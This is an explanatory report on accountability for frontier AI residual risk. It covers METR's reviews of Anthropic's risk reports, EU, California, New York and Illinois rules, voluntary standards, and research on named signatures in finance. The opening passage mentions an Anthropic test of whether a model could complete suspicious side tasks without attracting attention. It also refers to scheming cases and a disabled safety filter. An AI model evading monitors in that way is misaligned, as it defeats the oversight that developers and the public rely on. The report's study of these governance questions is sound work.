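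Some of what METR learned was not in the report. Anthropic told it privately that an experiment testing whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained unnoticed errors.

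### A survey of 16 employees

In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research. By then, most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for the models, so the "very low" rating was based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

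METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the lowest answer available in the survey of 16 employees was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, the survey would have given the most reassuring result possible. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in a percentage. It also objected to the survey's framing, which referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

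Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic sent follow-up messages only to those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR had no particular reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

METR later found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It counted this as a significant issue because Anthropic had treated a missing answer as a "no". METR's own March review had repeated the mistake, stating that all five changed their answers. METR discovered the error only because it looked at the same survey again two months later.

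METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. If AI ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enough to be dangerous.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied substantially on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the absence of credible accounts of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of science. It would probably have disagreed if it had used only the report's evidence. The rating may well have been correct in February, but the people who approved it had weaker grounds than "very low" implied.

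### Who can stop a review from appearing?

Barrett's team reviewed a public document, so it could publish its findings freely, but it could not find out whether Google had an unreleased hazard log or description of the deployed system. METR has seen confidential material, and in return has given companies some control over what it publishes.

Anthropic could veto publication of METR's March and May reviews. It never did, and the only change it obtained was that METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic also let METR mention publicly that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if no review had been published. METR wants future agreements to let companies only redact sensitive details.

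METR has since had mixed success in publishing reviews without developers' approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers several developers, none of which had the right to approve the report. METR called this a meaningful improvement but cautioned that the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A month later, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve first. The evaluation again drew partly on OpenAI's own answers to a questionnaire.

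METR does not accept payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies provide it with access and free use of their models. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, also from METR, lists a second multi-month risk assessment exercise, from August to October 2026, and proposes that developers regularly share evidence about incidents inside the company. Any such arrangement depends on the developers agreeing to it. Anthropic requires outside review in some circumstances, but it wrote that rule itself and can change it.

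## What does the law require to be stated and signed?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States requires a named person to accept the residual risk of a frontier model. The EU's AI Act requires companies to judge whether residual risk is acceptable, but only for certain high-risk uses and not before December 2027. A voluntary EU code applies a similar test to frontier models. California requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and New York and Illinois soon will too, but none of these states requires them to conclude that the risk is acceptable. Illinois will also require an outside auditor's signature.

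### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act classes a system as high-risk mainly because of what people use it for. Software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan is high-risk, and so is AI that keeps a lift safe. A frontier model is not high-risk in itself, but a company that builds a recruitment tool on one may have to meet the rules for high-risk systems as the tool's provider.

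The European Commission's *Article 9*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, requires that the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk both be "judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who makes this judgement or how much risk is too much, so in practice the provider decides both. (ISO 14971 leaves medical device makers in much the same position.) Providers must first reduce risk through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls, then give information and perhaps training to the organisations that will use the system. They must also set their test thresholds in advance, which makes it harder to lower the pass mark after a bad result.

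The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Read literally, it excludes any risk that nobody knows how to reduce, even if such risks make up most of the residual risk.

An early draft of the AI Act required "any" residual risk to be judged acceptable. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* called this approach unworkable and supported amendments that would let companies consider what was reasonable and compare costs with benefits. The final text refers to "relevant" residual risk. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the Act using the British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. That would give providers a test for when to stop reducing risk, but the words are not in Article 9, and a court might not accept this interpretation.

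Article 13 requires the provider to describe the system's limits in the instructions it gives to organisations that use the system. The instructions must state the expected accuracy, anything foreseeable that could reduce it, and any foreseeable use or misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If a recruitment tool is less accurate on translated CVs, the employer should learn this from the instructions. The instructions do not have to explain why the provider found the overall residual risk acceptable. Regulators can find a fuller account in the technical documentation, but job applicants, who bear much of the risk, receive neither document.

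The provider of a high-risk system must draw up a declaration that the system complies with the Act, and the declaration must include the name, job and signature of the person who signs on the provider's behalf. Since Article 9 is among the requirements, the signature implies that the company has judged the residual risk acceptable. But the Act does not require the signatory to have made that judgement, or even to have read the hazard analysis. A compliance manager could sign the declaration when it was the head of engineering who had accepted the risks.

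These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

### How the EU code deals with frontier models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. Their providers must assess and mitigate that risk, but the Act does not require them to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. That requirement comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. The Commission describes the Code as voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Companies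 that sign can use the Code to help show that they comply with the Act, and others can show this in some other way.

A company that signs has to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached. For biological weapons, a company might define three tiers: a model that explains published virology, a model that guides a novice through laboratory work, and a model that designs new pathogens. The company describes the safeguards each tier would need and explains why its criteria keep the risk acceptable. It then applies those criteria to each risk and to the overall risk.

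The company must also leave a safety margin for what it may have got wrong. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, or that someone gets round the safeguards or turns them off. Anthropic's disabled filter is an example of the last.

Suppose a company will accept a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a disaster and estimates the chance at 1 in 20,000. If its past assessments understated risk by a factor of three, the corrected estimate is 1.5 in 10,000, which is above its limit. The Code suggests considering the accuracy of similar assessments in this way, but it does not set the size of the margin. It also lets companies estimate risk in words such as "moderate", and it is unclear how to add a margin to such a rating. A company could raise the rating by one level, roughly as Anthropic did for misalignment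 in August 2026.

If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not proceed. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. This rule is firmer than Anthropic's policy, which sets no level of risk at which Anthropic must always stop. But each company writes the criteria it has to meet, which weakens the rule.

### What goes in the Model Report

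The company explains its decision in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Among other things, the European Commission expects the report to include:

- a detailed justification of why the risk is acceptable, with the safety margins used
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
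- assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model and build it into other systems
- an estimate of each risk, and a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities
- the limitations of the safeguards, for example that training a model not to misbehave may make later misbehaviour harder to spot
- how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision

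Together, these items amount to a residual risk statement. Google DeepMind's scheming case, by contrast, did not explain why the doubts it listed were acceptable. The company must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can see what a "pass" looked like.

The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must provide an interim version with the justification immediately. The company publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out commercially sensitive details.

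### Who is responsible inside the company?

The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. A company can arrange them to suit its structure, but the Code presumes that it complies if it assigns them as follows:

| Role | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run those activities |
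| Assurance | Someone such as the head of internal audit, who reports to the board or an independent body on whether the process is adequate |

The head of research or product is a sensible risk owner because that person can change or delay the model. That person usually also wants to release it, so the Code assigns monitoring to someone else. Several developers' own frameworks do not clearly provide this useful separation.

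The table does not specify who accepts the risk. Under the Code, a report is "confirmed" once it has "received required approvals under the applicable governance procedures". The company writes those procedures, so it could require the chief executive's signature or a committee vote. The company must keep a record of its key decisions and show it to the AI Office on request, so an investigator could probably find out who accepted the risk. But a company can follow the whole chapter without naming anyone as the person who accepted it.

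The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026. It can request information, gain access to models and have them recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

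### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with weapons, certain harmful acts by the model without supervision, or loss of control of the model.

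Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including its risk thresholds, its safeguards and its internal governance. One of the ten is how it reviews its assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy". The developer must therefore describe its review, but the law does not require it to conclude that the risk is acceptable.

The developer must also comply with its own framework, so a voluntary promise in it can become a legal duty. If the framework requires the chief executive to accept the residual risk before a release, releasing the model without that acceptance breaks the law. The developer can remove this requirement by changing the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

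The developer publishes a transparency report before or at release, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. The developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

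The law also limits one marginal risk argument. A developer may disregard the risk from information only if similar information is publicly available from a source "other than a foundation model", such as a textbook. It cannot disregard the risk merely because a competitor's model would give the same answer.

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The rule does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. According to the California State Assembly, legislators added this exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation before passing the bill.

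Suppose a residual risk statement claims that a filter screens all traffic, but the filter is off on one platform. If the managers who approved the statement knew this, the exception would not protect the company. If they had recently checked the filter and it failed afterward, the exception probably would. The case is harder if the company honestly believed the claim but never checked it, because a court would have to decide whether not checking was reasonable.

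This rule gives developers a reason to check their assumptions, but it may also encourage vagueness, because "the risk is very low" is harder to disprove than "the filter screens all traffic." The good-faith exception partly removes the incentive to be vague, since a company that states a number and shows how it reached that number has evidence that the statement was reasonable.

Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, so the publicity might hurt more than the fine. SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law. These employees may be the only people able to tell the attorney general that a published risk rating was much lower than the internal one.

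### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The Act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law, and large developers must likewise publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments. They have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California.

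An earlier version went further and would have required developers to "designate senior personnel" responsible for compliance, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Even that duty concerned running the compliance process, not accepting the risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced that article. The final version also left out independent audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

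National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* does not list a signed acceptance of risk among the law's main duties. The duties it lists include registration and regular summaries of the risk from internal use, which go to DIGIT, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) adds that large developers must renew their declaration to the state at least every two years.

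New York has prepared to enforce these rules. It has opened an online portal where large developers must register by 1 January. On 17 November 2026, its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit. A new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. An outside expert reviewing a framework may therefore ask who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, although the developer may have no legal duty to name anyone.

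### Illinois and the auditor's signature

Governor J. B. Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties for large developers begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The lead auditor signs the report to certify its results, and within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

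That signature covers whether the developer complied with the law, not whether the auditor or anyone else accepts the risk from the model. A developer that follows its framework could release a model that most experts think is too dangerous and still pass the audit, if the framework allows the release.

The audit may still cover the residual risk statement, because the auditor checks compliance with a whole section of the Act, which contains the same rule against misleading statements as California's law. An auditor who finds that a "very low" rating rests on a survey with a badly worded question could arguably report the rating as misleading. The auditor must also assess how the developer designates and empowers the senior people responsible for its safety process. If the sales department can overrule those people, the auditor has a reason to report it.

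The developer only has to name three employees to the state, all as contacts. The main contact must receive official enquiries about the Act, but need not have taken any part in deciding to release a model.

### Federal pressure and the White House accord

These state laws may be changed or replaced. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. A developer planning its sign-off process around a 2028 audit in Illinois therefore has to allow for federal rules replacing that audit.

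On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to press reports, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". The six executives signed a promise about their companies' conduct, not a statement accepting the risk of a particular model. The board committees could still be useful if the companies let them refuse a release.

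### What voluntary standards add

Some voluntary standards specify who decides more clearly than the laws do. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations document the residual risks to buyers and users of an AI system, and any risks they cannot or will not measure. It also recommends that they decide explicitly whether to proceed with development or deployment, and make executive leadership responsible for decisions about risk. Each organisation sets its own level of acceptable risk. Unlike NIST's framework for federal computer systems, this one does not require an authorizing official to sign.

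ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Once the organisation has planned its safeguards, "designated management" must approve the plan and the acceptance of the residual risks. This is close to a formal sign-off, and an outside body can certify that the organisation has this process. Certification does not show that management was right to accept any particular risk.

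ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk and builds on ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management. In that approach, a risk owner has both the accountability and the authority to manage a risk. Someone who is accountable but cannot delay a release can do little about the risk. Decision-makers should also know how much risk remains after treatment. Companies cannot be certified against ISO/IEC 23894, but a customer could make its recommendations, or those of the other two standards, binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract.

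### Should the law require a name?

| Law or standard | Must the company state residual risk? | Must someone judge it acceptable? | Must a named person sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Limits and foreseeable risks, in the instructions | Yes, the provider | For compliance with the Act, not for the risk itself |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes, the company | No |
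| California SB 53 | Only summaries of assessments and their results | No | No |
| New York RAISE | Much the same as California | No | Not for the risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as California | No | The lead auditor, for the audit |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Not among the reported terms | Not among the reported terms | Not for the risk of a model |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (voluntary) | Yes | Someone decides whether to proceed | No |
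| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Yes | Yes, designated management | Management must approve, but the standard prescribes no signature |

One argument for going further is that it would add little work for developers. Somebody at every developer already decides whether to release a model, and OpenAI's April 2025 framework made its chief executive responsible for accepting residual risk. A law could require the developer to send the regulator that person's name, the date, and the version of the model and report they approved. The EU already requires a name and signature on the declaration for a recruitment tool, so it would be odd to call the same requirement too burdensome for a frontier model. Some financial rules go further and make certain executives personally certify their companies' accounts.

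If the law places a duty only on the company, everyone there may also assume that someone else has decided. This is especially likely when a company uses a model internally, because there may be no launch to prompt a decision. If the law required the company to name a decision-maker before internal use began, that person would still have time to refuse.

Opponents can reply that a signature means little when the law sets no limit on risk. An executive who signs for a "very low" risk has committed to almost nothing, and a regulator would struggle to prove the executive wrong. The company might also give the task to somebody junior who cannot stop a release but will take the blame if it goes badly. Personal liability could encourage signatories to have lawyers remove every doubt from the report. A board's deadlines may also contribute more to a catastrophe than the person who signed.

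Careful drafting could meet some of these objections. The law could require the signatory to have the power to refuse the release, which would rule out a junior employee. It could protect signatories who make honest and reasonable mistakes, as California already does for companies, and keep the company liable too so that the board does not escape responsibility. But a signature on a vague document would still not be useful. In California, an executive would currently be signing a summary that need not conclude that the risk is acceptable. The EU's Model Report must already contain the justification, the assumptions and the conditions under which the justification would fail, so the AI Office would gain more from a signature on it.

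## Does a named signature improve the decision?

A named signature probably makes people take more care, but there is little good evidence that it leads to better decisions. British bank managers report acting more responsibly since the law began to hold them individually accountable. Studies of executives and auditors who sign company accounts have produced mixed results on whether the accounts improved. None of this research concerns AI. A signer who does not understand a safety case cannot judge the risk, even if they have a lot to lose.

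### How a signature should help

Someone who knows they will answer for a result should ask harder questions before approving it, and refuse if the answers are poor. Suppose an executive has to sign for the risk from the coding agent in the earlier example, and sees that the estimate rests on an audit that found only two flaws. She might accept that as one of eight people on a committee, but if hers is the only name on the form, she is more likely to ask what a bigger audit would find and to keep the agent out of use until someone does one.

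For a named signature to improve the decision, the signer has to know enough to ask the right question, be able to refuse, and expect somebody to notice a bad decision. The people who signed for the Nimrod could have refused, but had not read the reports properly. In a 1999 review of experiments, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability makes people think more critically mainly when they learn of it before forming an opinion. It also helps if they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. An executive who first hears about the signature on launch day, from a chief executive who obviously wants to launch, meets neither condition.

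Bad decisions about catastrophic risk are also hard to notice. If an executive accepts a risk believing it is 1 in 10,000 a year when it is really 1 in 100, there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a disaster, and by then the executive will probably have retired with a good record.

### Executives who certify company accounts

The best-studied signatures are those of American executives. After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made chief executives and chief financial officers personally certify their companies' accounts.

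Shortly before the Act passed, the US financial regulator ordered the heads of 688 large companies to certify their earnings by 14 August 2002. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem used the deadline as a natural experiment in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*. If a signature gave investors new information, share prices should have risen at companies that certified and fallen at those that did not, but they did neither. According to Florida State University (2007), Haslem's explanation was that investors had already worked out which companies were good and which were bad.

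*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reached the opposite conclusion about the same order, because companies that certified gained value on average after adjusting for market movements. Either way, share prices show only what investors believed, not whether anyone prepared the accounts more carefully.

Other researchers looked for earnings management, the use of accounting choices to make profits look better or smoother. *The Sarbanes-Oxley act and mitigation of earnings management* found that the 2002 order reduced it by one measure but not by another. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose executives certified voluntarily were less likely to inflate their earnings, but honest companies may have been more willing to volunteer. The same problem would affect any comparison between AI developers that choose to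 publish signed risk acceptances and those that don't.

*Does CEO/CFO certification impact earnings quality?* (Shette and Kuntluru, 2025) had a better comparison, because a 2013 Indian law made executives certify annual accounts but not quarterly results. A company with a profit of 798 million rupees may be tempted to report 800 million, which looks much better. If many companies do this, the second digit of reported profits will be 0 too often and 9 too rarely. Under a statistical pattern called Benford's law, the second digit in untouched figures should be 0 about 12% of the time and 9 about 8.5% of the time.

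Shette and Kuntluru checked 4,128 companies. Annual profits departed significantly from the pattern in the two years before the law, but not in the two years after. Quarterly profits showed no improvement. This is some of the strongest evidence for signatures, since the same executives were responsible for both sets of figures. However, auditors examine annual accounts more thoroughly than quarterly ones, and the law changed other rules too, so the signature may not explain all of the improvement.

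Financial accounts describe the past, and an auditor or a whistleblower can show that they are wrong, whereas a risk rating is a forecast that may never be tested that way. The evidence therefore applies better to a safety case's factual statements about safeguards than to its risk rating. A developer could ask its signatory to certify the main facts separately from the rating.

### What happens to executives who sign for something false?

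The certification rule has not led to successful prosecutions of executives, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Sarbanes-Oxley Changed Firms’ Responses to Announcements of Earnings Restatements* (2021). The post reports that companies forced to correct their accounts nevertheless became much more likely to replace the chief executive, because investors and the press had come to expect it.

In *The Certification Effect of New Legislation*, the same researchers (Pozner, Mohliver and Moore, 2022) studied 410 companies that announced corrections between 1997 and 2006, and found a more complicated pattern when they split the companies into two groups. Section 404 of the Act requires outside experts to review a company's financial controls, but companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands were exempt. After the Act, the exempt companies became 45% more likely to replace their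 chief executive following a correction, while companies that had to comply became 26% less likely to do so.

Chief executives in both groups had to certify their accounts, so the signature cannot explain the difference. Pozner and her co-authors think having to meet the stricter rules made a company look respectable, which protected its chief executive. Exempt companies had to show in some other way that they took the problem seriously. These companies did not replace more chief financial officers, who have more direct control over the accounts, which suggests they partly wanted a visible gesture.

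An AI developer might benefit in the same way. After an accident, a company with a signed safety case and a clean audit could argue that it did everything expected of it, and its chief executive might be at less personal risk than the head of a company with neither. If executives expect this, the paperwork could weaken the fear of consequences that the signature is meant to create.

### Auditors who sign their own names

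Governments have also tried attaching the lead partner's name to the audit of a company's accounts. That partner is more like an outside reviewer of a safety case than the person who accepts the risk, but the question of whether a name improves the decision is similar.

Britain began requiring the partner in charge of an audit to sign the audit report. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found that in the following year, companies made fewer suspicious adjustments and were less likely to reach an earnings target. Auditors expressed formal reservations more often, and audit fees rose. The improvement generally remained in comparisons with matched companies in the United States and the rest of Europe. But *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner* found no substantial change on several measures after the Netherlands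 introduced a similar requirement.

The United States chose a weaker rule. Its audit regulator first proposed a personal signature, arguing that "the act of signing itself" has psychological effects. Accounting firms objected that their partners already felt accountable and would face more lawsuits. A compromise took effect in January 2017. The partner still signs the firm's name, and the firm discloses the partner's name on a separate form up to 35 days later.

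Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, compared the same companies before and after the American rule and found that several measures of quality improved. They then compared that change with the change at companies the rule had not newly affected, such as those that already disclosed the partner at shareholder meetings, to remove any trend both groups shared. In this comparison, eight of the nine measures of audit quality showed no significant effect. The exception was that companies recognised bad news in their earnings sooner. Fees rose by about 4% relative to one comparison group, but not significantly relative to another.

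A developer whose safety cases improve after it introduces signatures could wrongly credit the signatures, which is the mistake the second comparison exposed. The safety cases may be improving anyway, as staff gain experience and outside reviewers publish criticism. The American result might also mean that a name on a form has less effect than a signature on the report, but little changed when Dutch partners signed.

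### Senior managers in British banks

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime is the closest parallel to a risk owner at an AI company, because it makes a manager answer for a whole area of the business. Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, describes it as a move away from collective responsibility after the financial crisis. It began with banks and similar lenders in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other regulated financial firms, according to the *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* page of the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two regulators that run it. A regulator must approve senior managers before they start, and can penalise them if something goes wrong in their area and they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

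The other regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), evaluated the rules in its *Evaluation of SMCR 2020* (2020), for which officials interviewed practitioners, questioned the PRA's own supervisors and surveyed a sample of 140 firms. About 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour, according to DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, gives the number as 120 and objects that this is less than 10% of the firms the rules cover.

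Firms were telling their own regulator whether its rules worked, which is a bigger problem than the sample size. With 120 firms chosen at random, the true figure would probably be within about 4 percentage points of 95%.

The industry's own survey was also favourable. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* reports that the trade association UK Finance questioned 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and concluded that banks had become more cautious, though it found less evidence of change among other staff. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) describes interviews in which some people reported more conscientious decisions and clearer records, while others complained of managers who "lawyer up" and avoid risk to protect themselves. Both groups may be right, since a clearer record of a decision also protects the person who made it.

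Fear of punishment may not explain why managers change their behaviour. *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025) concludes that weak enforcement appears to matter little, except for the signal it sends. The government still values the regime's overall effect, although HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) sets out plans to make it less burdensome.

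These findings make it plausible that a named risk owner at an AI developer would pay closer attention and keep better records. They don't show that the owner would make fewer mistakes, because nobody compared the banks' decisions with those of similar banks not covered by the rules. An AI developer also has no regulator that approves its managers and can remove them.

### The experiments on signing at the top

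Three well-known studies seemed to show that the signature itself makes people more honest. In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people cheated less if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. Two of the studies took place in a laboratory. In the third, customers of a car insurer who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more miles, which would raise their premiums. Several government agencies changed their forms as a result.

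In 2020, Ariella Kristal and colleagues, including all five original authors, reported that they could not reproduce the effect. Five variations on the experiment, with 4,559 participants, and a close repeat of one of the laboratory studies, with 1,235 participants, found no difference between signing first and signing last. The next year, the academics who write the blog Data Colada presented strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

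The failed replications concern where people sign, so they don't prove that signatures are useless, but they remove the best-known reason for thinking that a cleverly designed form could make people more honest. The participants were reporting facts they already knew, such as their score on a puzzle. An executive who accepts the risk from an AI model usually has a different problem, because even an honest person may not know how large the risk is.

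### When many people sign

If every department head signs, each may assume that another has done the checking. This was a common complaint about British banks before 2016. The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn said committee decisions and overlapping reporting lines made it hard to establish who was responsible. In 2013 a parliamentary commission described senior bankers as sheltering behind an "accountability firewall".

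Suppose one careful reader has a 60% chance of spotting a serious flaw in a safety case. If five equally careful readers work independently, the chance that at least one of them spots it is 99%. If each of the five skims the document because four others are reading it, and so has only a 10% chance, the combined chance falls to 41%, which is lower than that of one careful reader.

Several signatures can still be useful if each covers something different. The head of security might sign that the filters are on, and the head of testing might sign that the tests used the released version of the model. One person then has to sign for the conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. The others didn't make that judgement, so that person can't blame them for it.

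### When the signer has no control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. She argues that just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been watching a video and bore some of the blame, but Uber had designed the system and chosen to rely on one person to monitor it.

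A risk owner below an AI developer's chief executive could be in a similar position, because other people train the model and set the launch date and testing budget.

Defenders of named responsibility can answer that this is a reason to choose the signer more carefully. The objection is weaker for a chief executive, who controls the budget and the launch date and may be better protected than junior staff after an accident. For anyone more junior, the company should agree in advance which results would require the signer to refuse. Refusing is much easier when the signer can point to a rule than when they have to announce a personal doubt to colleagues who have worked on the launch for months. If a more senior person overrules the refusal, that person's name should replace the owner's on the acceptance.

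### Has a company the right to accept this risk?

Even a perfectly accountable signer would not resolve a deeper objection, that the company earns money from the release while most of the people who could be harmed have no say. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue that private companies must not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough". They point out that food and drug manufacturers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their products' safety. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds as well as check them. They doubt that industry bodies are independent, since the leading developers provide nearly all of those bodies' funding.

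The company's incentives are a problem even if it estimates the risk honestly. In an invented example, a developer expects to earn $2 billion from a release that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the release makes sense for society only if users gain at least another $8 billion. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth, say $500 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion and it expects to come out at least $1.5 billion ahead. Making an executive answer to shareholders for the company's losses would not close the gap between the company's expected loss and society's.

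Developers can reply that no public body currently sets a limit, and that someone has to decide in the meantime. Refusing every release would also deprive people of the benefits. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, accept part of this. They say regulators should, in principle, set the acceptable level of risk through democratic processes, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures. Until then, they want developers to state their own limit, consult the public about it, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. They note that developers already set a limit implicitly when they choose their safeguards, but outsiders usually can't tell what it is.

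A stated limit is better than a hidden one because the public can object to it, but stating it doesn't give the company permission to take the risk. A signature could make matters worse if it led people to think that someone with the proper authority had approved the risk. The signer should therefore state on whose behalf they are accepting it. For most frontier models, that would be the company alone.

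### Separating the risk owner, oversight and audit

Campos and colleagues also propose dividing responsibility much as the EU's Code of Practice does. A senior manager owns each risk, the board oversees that manager's decisions, and independent auditors test the safeguards and the process. A chief risk officer challenges the owners but owns no risk.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, by contrast, helps approve the result, which gives the officer a veto but also a stake in the decision. A company could instead give an advisory officer the right to delay a release until the board has heard the objection.

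At the coding-agent company, Ann Reed, the head of engineering, owns the risk that a serious flaw goes live. A chief risk officer asks why the audit covered only 1,000 changes. The board's risk committee decides whether Reed may go ahead while the plausible range still extends above the committee's limit. An auditor picks 50 recent changes and checks that both reviewers approved them. At least three people who don't depend on Reed for promotion have a reason to find out if her figures are wrong.

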